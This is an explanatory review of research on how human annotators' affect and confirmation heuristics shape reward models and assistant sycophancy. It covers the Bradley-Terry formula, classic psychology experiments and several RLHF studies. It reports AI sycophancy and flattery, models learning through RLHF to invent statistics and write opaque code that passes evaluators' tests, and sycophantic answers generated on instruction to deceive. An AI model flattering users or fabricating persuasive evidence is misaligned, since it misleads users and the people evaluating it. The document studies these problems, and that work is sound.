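# Affect and confirmation heuristics in human preference data for reward models

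## How human choices become a reward, and the two mental shortcuts in question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that responds usefully to requests. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It depends on a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a number estimating how much people would like it. The reward model learns to make these estimates from preference data, which are records of the answer a person chose from two or more responses to the same prompt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to ideas from economics, philosophy and optimal control.

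People can choose an answer for poor reasons, such as because it is pleasant to read or because it repeats what they already believe. Psychologists studied these two habits, called the affect heuristic and confirmation bias, long before language models existed. If the people who produce preference data have these habits, the reward model may reward pleasantness and agreement, and the assistant may become sycophantic, which means that it agrees with, validates or flatters its user when the facts or good judgement do not warrant it. We need evidence to tell how much of assistants' sycophancy comes from these shortcuts, and that evidence is hard to interpret without some knowledge of how a choice becomes a reward.

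### The three training steps

Training begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers first collect comparisons from annotators, the people who compare or rate answers to produce training data. An annotator reads a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. Comparison suits the task because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and most people find it easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

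Lambert reproduces the interface that Anthropic used for its early work. The annotator talked with the model and chose between two possible replies on an eight-point scale, which had no midpoint and so allowed no ties. Anthropic's researchers then reduced these ratings to a binary signal for the reward model, as other groups have done with their own scales, so a faint preference counts the same as a strong one. The signal shows only that one person thought one reply was better than the other, and both replies may have been wrong.

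The second step is to fit the reward model. The model receives the prompt and the answer as text, and developers adjust its weights until the answers that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Since the model computes its scores from the text, whatever it learns from one pair carries over to others. If winning answers to thousands of prompts tend to open by thanking the user for the question, this opening will probably raise the score of an answer that no annotator has seen.

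Developers then train the assistant itself. The language model, called the policy at this stage, writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. No person needs to read these answers. Lambert describes the reward model as a proxy objective, since developers want good answers but optimise predicted approval. Where the two differ, training favours the answers with higher predicted approval, and a small bias in the scores can grow into a large one in the policy.

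### From a share of choices to a score

The link between choices and scores is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Lecture 8*, from the lecture notes on the website of Lambert's textbook, describes it as the backbone of reward modelling. Let d be the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. Then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. If A scores one point higher, it has a 73% chance of winning, and if it scores two points higher, it has an 88% chance.

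Reward modelling runs the formula backwards, from choices to scores. If a share p of annotators choose A, the score difference that matches their choices is

d = ln(p / (1 − p))

For a 60% preference, this is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Training usually minimises a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each actual choice. If 60 out of 100 annotators choose A, the average penalty is −0.6 ln P(A over B) − 0.4 ln P(B over A). Its slope with respect to d is P(A over B) − 0.6, which is zero exactly when the predicted probability is 60%. A reward model flexible enough to fit this pair will therefore learn a difference of about 0.41.

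This calculation does not account for why annotators preferred A. The difference is 0.41 whether the 60 annotators chose A because it was more accurate or because it opened with a compliment.

If a fifth of the annotators stop reading and click at random, the 60% share falls to 58% and the score difference shrinks from 0.41 to about 0.32, but the better answer stays ahead. By contrast, a shared taste for compliments can put the more flattering of two equally good answers ahead, and hiring more annotators with the same taste makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

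Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* using a parameter β, which multiplies d in the formula. A low β describes people whose choices are close to random, and a high β describes people who nearly always pick the answer with the higher reward. The version above has β equal to 1. Developers normally fix one value for all comparisons, which treats every departure from people's real preferences as uniform noise, so a bias that annotators share ends up in the reward.

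*Lecture 8* points out that preferences have many dimensions and that the reward model reduces them to one number. Accuracy and warmth both add to that number, so in principle enough of one can make up for a lack of the other.

### Where human comparisons stand in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward, and they are expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract with a data vendor at around $500,000, and a typical contract runs for about six weeks. Many teams new to the method do without human data and have another language model compare answers, or use a reward model that someone else has trained. Some developers have an AI judge mark answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task. In other cases a program can check the answer, such as whether the solution to a math problem is right, or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter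 g, as the prompt asked.

Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He reports that professional workforces still generate the datasets for the most popular models, and that companies also collect choices and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from ordinary users. As of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

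The two shortcuts matter more for some of these sources than for others. Charm cannot affect an automatic check of a sum, but it can have some effect on scores from AI judges and rubrics. People write the criteria, and according to Horter and colleagues, language models tend to pick up human cognitive biases in pretraining and later tuning, so an AI judge may also reward agreement. The shortcuts probably matter most for advice, opinion and explanation, where no program can determine which answer is better.

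### The affect heuristic

A heuristic is a mental shortcut that replaces a hard judgement with an easy one. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) defines affect as the quality of "goodness" or "badness" that a person attaches to something and feels, consciously or not, when they encounter it. Slovic and colleagues argue that people consult a pool of such feelings about objects and events when they have to judge, because relying on a ready impression takes less effort than weighing pros and cons. A person uses the affect heuristic when they judge something by the feeling it evokes instead of by its merits.

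The best-known experiment concerns risk. People tend to rate risky technologies as useless and useful ones as safe, although in reality risk and usefulness, if anything, go together, because society has little reason to tolerate something both dangerous and useless. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, suspected that a general like or dislike of a technology drives both ratings. They gave 213 students short texts about nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, each covering only risks or only benefits, and had them rate both qualities on ten-point scales before and after reading. A paragraph on the good safety record of nuclear power lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised its benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02, though the text contained nothing about benefits.

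Among the trials in which the text shifted the rating it was meant to shift, the other rating moved as predicted in only 45%, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

Finucane and colleagues ran a companion experiment with 54 students and gave half of them about five seconds per item. Across participants, the average correlation between rated risk and rated benefit was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. Correlations within each person's own ratings differed less (−0.45 against −0.33), and that difference was only marginally significant. If annotators resemble these students, those who are hurried should rely more on feeling.

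An experiment by Sherman and co-workers, summarised by Slovic and colleagues, looks more like annotation. Participants learned Chinese characters with English meanings, half of them pleasant, such as "beauty", and half unpleasant, such as "disease". They then saw pairs of characters and picked the one they preferred, choosing characters with pleasant meanings 70% of the time. Their preferences stayed the same after the experimenters told them that the true meanings were neutral words like "desk". In a reward model, a 70% preference would become a score difference of about 0.85.

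It is less clear that feeling causes such results. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the three technologies on 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. It found the same inverse pattern, except that information about low benefits did not raise the perceived risk. But the researchers stress that neither their study nor the original gives direct evidence that affect produces the pattern. Participants may have inferred one rating from the other, or taken "risky" to mean something like "bad".

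### Confirmation bias

Nickerson (1998) defines confirmation bias as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways "partial to existing beliefs, expectations, or a hypothesis in hand".

The classic demonstration of the seeking half is a number puzzle. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a simple rule, and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each triple fitted, and they were to announce the rule only when highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. A student who suspects "numbers going up in twos" and tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 will hear that both fit, but these replies don't help distinguish the two rules, because every such triple satisfies both. Only a triple that breaks the student's own guess, such as 1, 2, 7, can reveal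 the mistake.

Six students announced the right rule on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong one, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight triples on average, many of which contradicted ideas they were considering. The 22 had tried fewer than four, nearly all consistent with what they already thought.

An annotator judges two answers already on the screen rather than searching for evidence, so an experiment on capital punishment is a closer model. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) recruited 48 undergraduates, some for the death penalty and some against it, and showed them all the same two purported studies. One seemed to show that the death penalty deters crime, and the other that it does not. As Lord and colleagues had predicted, each group found the results and procedures that supported its own view more convincing.

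The confirmation heuristic, in the sense that concerns preference data, is the habit of judging a claim or an argument more favourably because it fits a belief one already holds. Judging by prior belief can produce a good label, as when a chemist marks down an answer for contradicting basic chemistry. It causes problems when the belief is false, or when the annotator accepts a bad argument because its conclusion is true.

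### Four routes into the data

A user might write that she has a cold, is sure that antibiotics will shorten it, and wants to know how to ask her doctor for some. One answer is warm, agrees with her and suggests what to say. The other is a curt statement that viruses cause colds and that antibiotics do not act on viruses. If an annotator picks the warm answer, there are at least four possible explanations.

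The annotator may have chosen the response because they liked its tone, which would be the affect heuristic. In that case, the medical claim would have mattered little, and the same annotator would presumably also have preferred a warm correction to a curt one.

Or the annotator may also think that antibiotics cure colds. The correction then looks wrong, and the agreeable answer looks well informed. This is the confirmation heuristic, and it could equally affect an annotator who finds gushing answers irritating.

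An annotator who knows that antibiotics don't work against a cold might still choose the warm answer. Many annotators may see their job as choosing on behalf of the user, and this user has made clear what she hopes to hear. The annotator then picks the answer that agrees with the belief in the prompt, without sharing that belief and perhaps without feeling much about either text. The annotator could even be conscientiously following an instruction to prefer helpful answers.

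Finally, the annotator may have preferred the warm answer because it sounded as if a doctor had written it. Annotators who cannot check a claim may judge it by signs of competence such as fluency, detail and an assured manner. This is close to the affect heuristic, since fluent prose is also pleasant to read. But time, subject knowledge or a reference book should help an annotator who mistakes confidence for correctness, whereas they do not make a cheerful tone less appealing.

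All four annotators produce the same record in the dataset, consisting of a prompt, two answers and a mark showing which one they chose. To tell their reasons apart, a researcher has to vary one thing at a time. Rewriting an answer in a different tone with the same content isolates the effect of tone. Asking annotators beforehand what they believe about colds would reveal the influence of their own opinions, and changing the belief in the prompt would show how far they defer to the user. Giving them an answer key would show whether they still prefer a confidently worded answer when they know it is wrong.

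Existing data often make it impossible to separate the user's belief from the annotator's, because the same person wrote the prompt and judged the answers. Lambert credits the researcher John Schulman with the open question of whether different people should do these two jobs to avoid sycophancy. This would be difficult in long conversations, which have to continue in real time from the answer just chosen.

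Most studies of preference data therefore have only choices and text to work with, and a cheerful answer that wins does not by itself prove an affect heuristic. It may have won because it was longer or better formatted, or because annotators gave too much weight to its first few words; Lambert lists all of these among the known biases of preference data. It may also have been more accurate. For a frightened or grieving user, warmth is arguably one of the merits of an answer, in which case an annotator who rewards it isn't taking a shortcut.

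Stronger evidence would require measuring the annotator's feelings, or changing them while keeping the text the same. Efendic and colleagues took a small step in this direction by asking their American participants about their mood, and found the link between risk and benefit somewhat stronger among those in a more pleasant mood. The annotation interfaces that Lambert describes record a choice, and sometimes a rating or a note on the conversation, but not how annotators feel or what they believed before they started reading.

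## How annotators judge answers that are confident but wrong

False confidence is the easiest of the four routes to test. A researcher who knows which answers are correct can count the errors annotators miss, without measuring what they feel or believe.

### Which errors lower an overall score

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked whether a single score for an answer reflects the faults that matter. They collected 900 answers from four models (Falcon 40B, MPT 30B and two sizes of Cohere's Command) and from human-written reference texts. The tasks were to summarize news articles, write product descriptions based on a specification, and answer how-to questions.

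One group of crowd workers checked each answer for ten kinds of error, including false statements, misstatements of the request, self-contradiction, irrelevance, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. A different group rated the overall quality of the same answers from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important.

Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score, using a Lasso regression, which sets the weights of weak predictors to zero. Six of the ten types kept some weight. Refusals lowered the score most, while false statements and misstatements of the request lowered it much less. The four types with no weight were the rarest, each occurring in under 1% of answers, so people may well care about harmful content even though it had no measured effect here.

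A refusal is obvious, whereas checking a fact takes work. Checkers agreed more about refusals (0.94) than about factual errors (0.64), where 1 is perfect agreement. The regression also covers only the errors that a checker noticed. Even those errors had little effect on scores, and an error that everybody misses cannot lower a score.

The researchers also planted mismatched answers, which the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. But the checkers also marked these answers more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt and their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that an annotator's early impression of an answer affects more specific judgements. Finucane and colleagues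 found a similar pattern when a text about the safety of nuclear power raised ratings of its benefits. Neither team measured feelings directly.

A checklist might help annotators notice errors. Annotators who had checked for errors gave overall scores that followed the errors more closely than the scores of annotators who had not seen the checklist. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, but it could partly be an artefact. Someone who dislikes an answer may both mark more errors in it and give it a lower score, which would link the two even if the checklist had no effect.

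Leaving the criteria open creates its own problem by giving annotators more room to disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement among annotators in preference datasets and traced most of it to factors such as an underspecified task or the style of the answer. Such disagreements differ from random clicking, which only shrinks the difference between answers' scores.

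### How assertive wording hides factual errors

In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues changed how the answers sounded by giving the models a hidden instruction before each prompt. In one version, they told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, as if it did not know the topic, and in another to sound authoritative and persuasive. In a third, they told it to use simple words, and in a fourth to use long words and technical terms. With a baseline, this made five conditions and 1,500 answers, some from Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF.

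The instructions might have changed how many errors the models actually made, so the researchers checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves. They treat their own marks as an estimate of the true rate but acknowledge that these were not strictly unbiased. The figures for factual errors, excluding refusals, were as follows.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowd workers | Answers with factual errors, according to the researchers |
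|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, but crowd workers marked errors in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones. The crowd workers' rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers and about a tenth of the researchers' rate for assertive answers. Misstatements of the request showed a similar pattern. Complex language had no comparable effect, since crowd workers found about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones.

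The researchers' percentages are based on few cases, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If they spread their 300 answers evenly, each condition had about 60, and the rates in the table correspond to between 6 and 15 faulty answers. The difference in direction is harder to dismiss, since the crowd workers saw fewer errors in assertive answers while the researchers, if anything, saw more.

The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they may have lacked the time. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.60 for each pair of answers checked for errors, and the median payment came to over £13 an hour, so the typical annotator spent less than three minutes on a pair. In that time they had to check both answers for a list of errors, which limited how much a search engine could help.

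This experiment mainly tests the confidence route, but it doesn't isolate confidence completely. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, so the instruction changed the content as well as the wording. The assertive instruction could also make a model more cheerful. When asked for a sloe gin recipe in this condition, Llama 2 called the drink classic and delicious and said it was delighted to help. Some of the annotators' apparent trust in expertise could therefore be a preference for friendliness.

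Annotators also rated assertive answers more highly overall. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with quality, compared with 0.53 for complexity, though Hosking and colleagues note that answers may have seemed more assertive because they were good. At the same rated quality, Llama 2 sounded more assertive than Command 52B. This might be an effect of RLHF, but the two models differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only weak evidence.

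Hosking and colleagues could not test how beliefs influence annotators' judgements. A request to summarise an article or describe a product contains no opinion for an answer to support, and the researchers did not ask annotators what they already thought about the topics.

### Votes from people who had stated an opinion

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, came closer to testing the annotator's own belief. They analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people submit a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one. Because voters write their own prompts, any opinion in a prompt is presumably the voter's own.

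Li and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo label answers for properties such as whether an answer contained errors, stated the model's limits, or supported a stance the user had expressed. They then estimated how much each property contributed to the choices of people and of 32 language models acting as judges. People favoured answers that supported their stance, disliked answers that stated the model's limits, and were less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo.

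A confirmation heuristic would produce this preference for supportive answers, but the way stances were identified limits the conclusion. The stance came from the wording of the prompt, and a language model labeled whether each answer supported it. This method misses beliefs that people held but didn't write down. It also includes matters of taste, where no answer could be wrong, so an answer can support a stance without agreeing inappropriately. Someone who asks for help defending an opinion also has good reason to prefer the answer that defends it.

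These votes also cannot separate the influence of the annotator's belief from that of the user's, or show whether annotators judged the agreeable answer accurate or enjoyed reading it. The study was observational, so supportive answers may have been better in ways that the list of properties did not cover.

Answers that admit their limits often give the user less help, and annotators may object to that rather than to the honesty. In the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and it is reasonable to mark down a refusal to answer a harmless question.

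Later comparisons of people and model judges partly support this distinction. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), answers that favoured concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility or embracing uncertainty did better with all three models tested as judges and worse with people. The difference was reversed for refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about four percentage points less favourable than people to answers that fulfilled a sensitive request instead of refusing it. People can apparently accept uncertainty about a subject and still dislike an answer that declines to help.

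The evidence on agreement is less consistent. In controlled comparisons in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people chose the sycophantic answer only about half the time, while language models acting as judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. Li and colleagues' finding that people favor answers that support their views, while models favor correct answers, may therefore depend on the models and prompts used at the time.

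### Answers that training made more convincing

Hosking and colleagues explicitly instructed models to give confident answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether training alone could make wrong answers more convincing. They compared how often people accepted wrong answers from the same model before and after RLHF.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers recruited 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each evaluator saw the question, the passage and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which is perhaps 3,700 words or 15 minutes of reading.

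In the programming task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run the program on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

Wen and colleagues trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments in this kind of task, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated students in a pilot study, who mostly relied on a few simple tests.

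The first pair of columns below gives the share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. The second pair gives the share of all judgements that were mistaken.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, after | All judgements mistaken, before | All judgements mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
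| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more often, but the share of correct answers barely rose. In the reading task with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Evaluators put in no less effort with the trained models than before training. They still used their full three minutes in the reading task, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

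The evaluators' comments suggest how the arguments persuaded them. Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the untrained version's evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and the model could switch from defending one answer to defending the other partway through. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more plausible. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

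In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so evaluators had to rely more on their tests.

The reading task tests whether confidence leads people to accept wrong answers under time pressure. The programming task suggests that people can also accept wrong answers without relying on the affect or confirmation heuristic. A student who wrongly approves a program because it passed five tests is misled by the limits of checking, not by a pleasant tone or a prior belief about the program. Wen and colleagues did not vary the warmth of the answers, and none of their tasks involved a user with an opinion. They also asked people whether an answer was correct, whereas annotators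 who produce preference data usually say which answer is better.

### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reading model was rarely given enough of the passage to answer, because the program cut each passage off after about 480 tokens. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, it classified about 86–88% as lacking the necessary information. The reward models were not given the passage, so they could only score how convincing an argument sounded. A policy trained under these conditions cannot learn to answer correctly and can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively.

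Chandna and colleagues then reran the version with the general reward model. In a setup close to the original, they reproduced the simulated part of the result, with the reward rising during training while accuracy fell slightly. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

The missing text does not fully explain the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. When Chandna and colleagues removed the text again but kept the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the pattern did not return. It seems to depend on several details of the original setup, which they lacked the computing budget to test separately.

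Wen and colleagues replied in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They pointed out that popular training software often cuts off long texts. They had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who cannot check a long article in time. This is a fair description of hurried annotation, but it builds an exaggerated form of the annotators' weakness into the reward, because even a rushed annotator can look up one quotation.

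The criticism applies more to what RLHF normally does to a model than to how people judge the answers. The human evaluators did have the passage, and they still accepted about two-thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Their doubts about the programming task are milder. About 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the model's input limit, which may have contributed to the dense and unreadable code, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this accounted for most of the effect on that task.

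## Anthropic's helpfulness data and the Claude 2 preference model

Wen and colleagues built their reward models for an experiment, whereas Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined one used to train a commercial assistant, Claude 2, which Anthropic released in 2023. The researchers worked at Anthropic, which calls its reward models preference models. Their paper, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, also analyses some of the human choices this model learned from. It is the first detailed test of the link between annotators' choices and an assistant's sycophancy.

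The researchers first measured sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They used three of the measures again when they studied training. For feedback sycophancy, a user asks for comments on a poem, an argument or a solution to a math problem, and mentions liking or disliking it. The researchers counted how often the comments were more positive than those the assistant gave without a stated opinion, then subtracted the rate for disliking from the rate for liking. Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy when the user hesitantly suggests an answer to a factual question. Mimicry sycophancy is the share of replies that repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem without mentioning the real poet, whom the assistant can name if asked directly.

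All five assistants were sycophantic to some degree. A wrong suggestion lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 by as much as 27%, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user asked if it was sure. Human feedback was a possible cause because it was used to train all five, but the assistants had other things in common, including pretraining on huge amounts of text.

### How Anthropic collected the comparisons

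The dataset is called hh-rlhf, where HH stands for "helpful and harmless". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Annotators could ask a language model for help with any text-based task, and at each turn they continued from the reply they considered more helpful and honest. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Sharma and colleagues left out a separate part of the dataset, in which annotators tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful one.

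The helpfulness part has about 118,000 comparisons. The first 44,000 used answers from a model without any RLHF. For another 52,000, an early reward model picked the answers, usually from 16 candidates each. The last 22,000 used models trained with RLHF and updated roughly every week. Many annotators were therefore choosing between answers that Anthropic had already selected, or trained a model to produce, to please earlier annotators. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the annotator expressed only the weakest preference.

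Most of the annotators were Americans working through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who produced about 80% of the data, and the others came from Upwork. At one stage, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the comparisons. Bai and colleagues decided whom to keep by reading samples of the annotators' conversations, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well, and did not screen anyone for the quality of their choices. They later found that they agreed with the annotators only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and they call this poor compared with similar projects.

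Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This could happen if training on many comparisons averages out individual annotators' mistakes. But because so few annotators did so much of the work, the habits of even two or three could have affected the scores.

Anthropic told annotators that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. But Bai and colleagues did not expect much fact-checking, and they report that annotators often preferred answers containing web links that did not work, even though one click would have revealed the problem. Links make an answer look well researched, so these choices are consistent with annotators judging answers by signs of competence.

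As on Chatbot Arena, annotators wrote their own prompts, so a preference for agreement could come from a confirmation heuristic. But the opinions in these prompts are less certain to have been the annotators' own. Anthropic paid people to think up conversations and generally discouraged them from repeating themselves, so some may have invented opinions to have something to talk about.

### What predicted the annotators' choices

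Sharma and colleagues drew 15,000 pairs of answers at random from the helpfulness data. GPT-4 then compared the two answers in each pair on a list of features, such as which was more truthful, better written, more empathetic or more in line with the user's beliefs. It could also find no difference. Each feature i thus received a value xᵢ of +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B had more, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used these values to predict the annotators' choices:

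P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the score difference split into one part for each feature. The weight wᵢ measures how much feature i contributes when all the others are equal. Sharma and colleagues estimated the weights with a Bayesian method, which starts from an assumption and revises it using the data. They assumed that each weight was probably close to zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, so a feature received a large weight only if the data supported it.

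The formula, which uses a couple of dozen rough comparisons, correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in 1,000 held-out pairs. A 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, and a difference this small could easily be chance. The formula's accuracy does not prove that annotators thought about any of these features, since a feature can predict choices merely because it tends to accompany something they did care about.

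No single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about six percentage points, from 50% to 56%. In the main analysis, matching the user's beliefs was the most predictive feature, followed by an authoritative tone, empathy, relevance and truthfulness. A reward model that learned a 56% preference exactly would score the preferred answer about 0.24 higher.

Annotators thus rewarded truth as well as agreement. The six points for agreement also apply to pairs that GPT-4 rated equally truthful, so they describe something like a tie-breaker. They do not measure how often an annotator chose a falsehood because it was agreeable. The formula does predict that annotators would slightly prefer an answer that agreed with them more but was less truthful, if nothing else differed. But this prediction comes from adding the two weights together. The formula has no term for how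 agreement and truth interact, so it gives agreement the same weight whether the annotator is right or wrong.

"Matches the user's beliefs" is also a broader category than it sounds. The researchers asked GPT-4 which answer agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs the user had stated, and separately which agreed better with those the user had implied. The category combines both questions. If a user mentions being a vegetarian and asks for dinner ideas, a recipe without meat matches their preferences better than one for roast chicken. An annotator who picks it is rewarding a good answer that involves no false claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) later narrowed the explanation by grading agreement in this dataset according to whether the user's claim was valid.

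The researchers merged the two questions because their estimated weights were negatively correlated. The data left it unclear how much of the effect came from stated beliefs and how much from implied ones. Reporting the joint effect was reasonable, but every other feature in the ranking was based on only one question, so merging may have helped agreement rank first.

The order of the features was not stable. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then again with one feature removed at a time. Agreement was always among the strongest predictors, but in some versions an authoritative tone was stronger. Such changes are expected when features overlap. An authoritative answer is often persuasive and well organised too, so if the analysis leaves out persuasiveness, some of that feature's effect is attributed to authority.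 Effects that differ by a point or two can easily switch order. The instructions given to GPT-4 described authoritative answers as confident or forceful and possibly lacking in nuance, which makes them similar to the assertive answers that crowd workers rated highly in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues.

The regression also depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels. Sharma and colleagues checked labels by hand and got similar results when Claude 2 did the labelling. But it is easier to judge whether an answer agrees with the user than whether it is true. If GPT-4 made more mistakes about truth than about agreement, the regression probably understates how much annotators cared about truth.

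The ranking gives only mixed support to the affect heuristic. Empathy came near the top, but friendliness, politeness, optimism and humour were all in the lower half. An annotator who picked the more pleasant answer should have favoured these too. But empathetic answers tend to be friendly, so the empathy weight may have absorbed some of the effect of friendliness.

### Corrections against persuasive falsehoods

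Sharma and colleagues next collected 266 misconceptions to create cases in which agreeing with the user meant saying something false. About 75 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, and about 50 from *Maintenance Phase*, a podcast about health fads. GPT-4 suggested the rest, and one of the researchers checked them using web searches and GPT-4. In each prompt, the user stated the misconception as an opinion and asked what the assistant thought.

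The misconceptions fall into eight difficulty levels, based on the probability Claude 2 gave each claim of being true. The easiest level includes the claim that money is the only form of wealth, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. Claude 2 gave 84% of the misconceptions less than a 5% chance of being true, so the easier levels differ little from one another.

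The answers were of three kinds:

- The bare correction was a single sentence, such as "I don't think that's right."
- The explained correction was a paragraph, written by a language model, on why the user was wrong.
- The sycophantic answer was a paragraph arguing that the user was right. In the example about the sun, it claimed that filters on NASA's cameras make the sun look white in photographs.

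To produce the sycophantic answers, the researchers told a model to deceive people subtly and convincingly. They drew 4,096 answers for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest, a procedure called best-of-N sampling. They describe no such selection for the explained corrections, so the comparison was uneven, with the best of several thousand false answers set against what seems to have been an ordinary true one. The selection suits the researchers' aim of imitating what a highly capable but sycophantic model might write, but it also means that we cannot tell from the results how often annotators face such a choice in normal data collection.

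Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. This is weak evidence of a bias towards agreement, because the sycophantic answer was also a polished paragraph, while the correction was a short sentence without reasons. A fairer test would also have paired a one-sentence agreement with an explained correction, or scored the same two answers after a prompt in which the user gave no opinion.

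Bai and colleagues had already seen reward models make a similar mistake when the user had expressed no opinion. In their example, a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant admits it doesn't know and suggests Google. The other answer is a fluent explanation with the wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors instead of 538. Their reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. The example may have been unusually difficult, because Anthropic's researchers wrote that answer and the reward models had been trained only on text written by language models. It still suggests that some of the 95% comes from detail and fluency.

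The preference model usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but at the hardest level it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time, or for about 15 of the 33 misconceptions. Some of the claims at that level are debatable, such as that the Weight Watchers program is "sensible and long-standing", or that a keto diet is a safe and effective way to lose weight. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions they used may be true.

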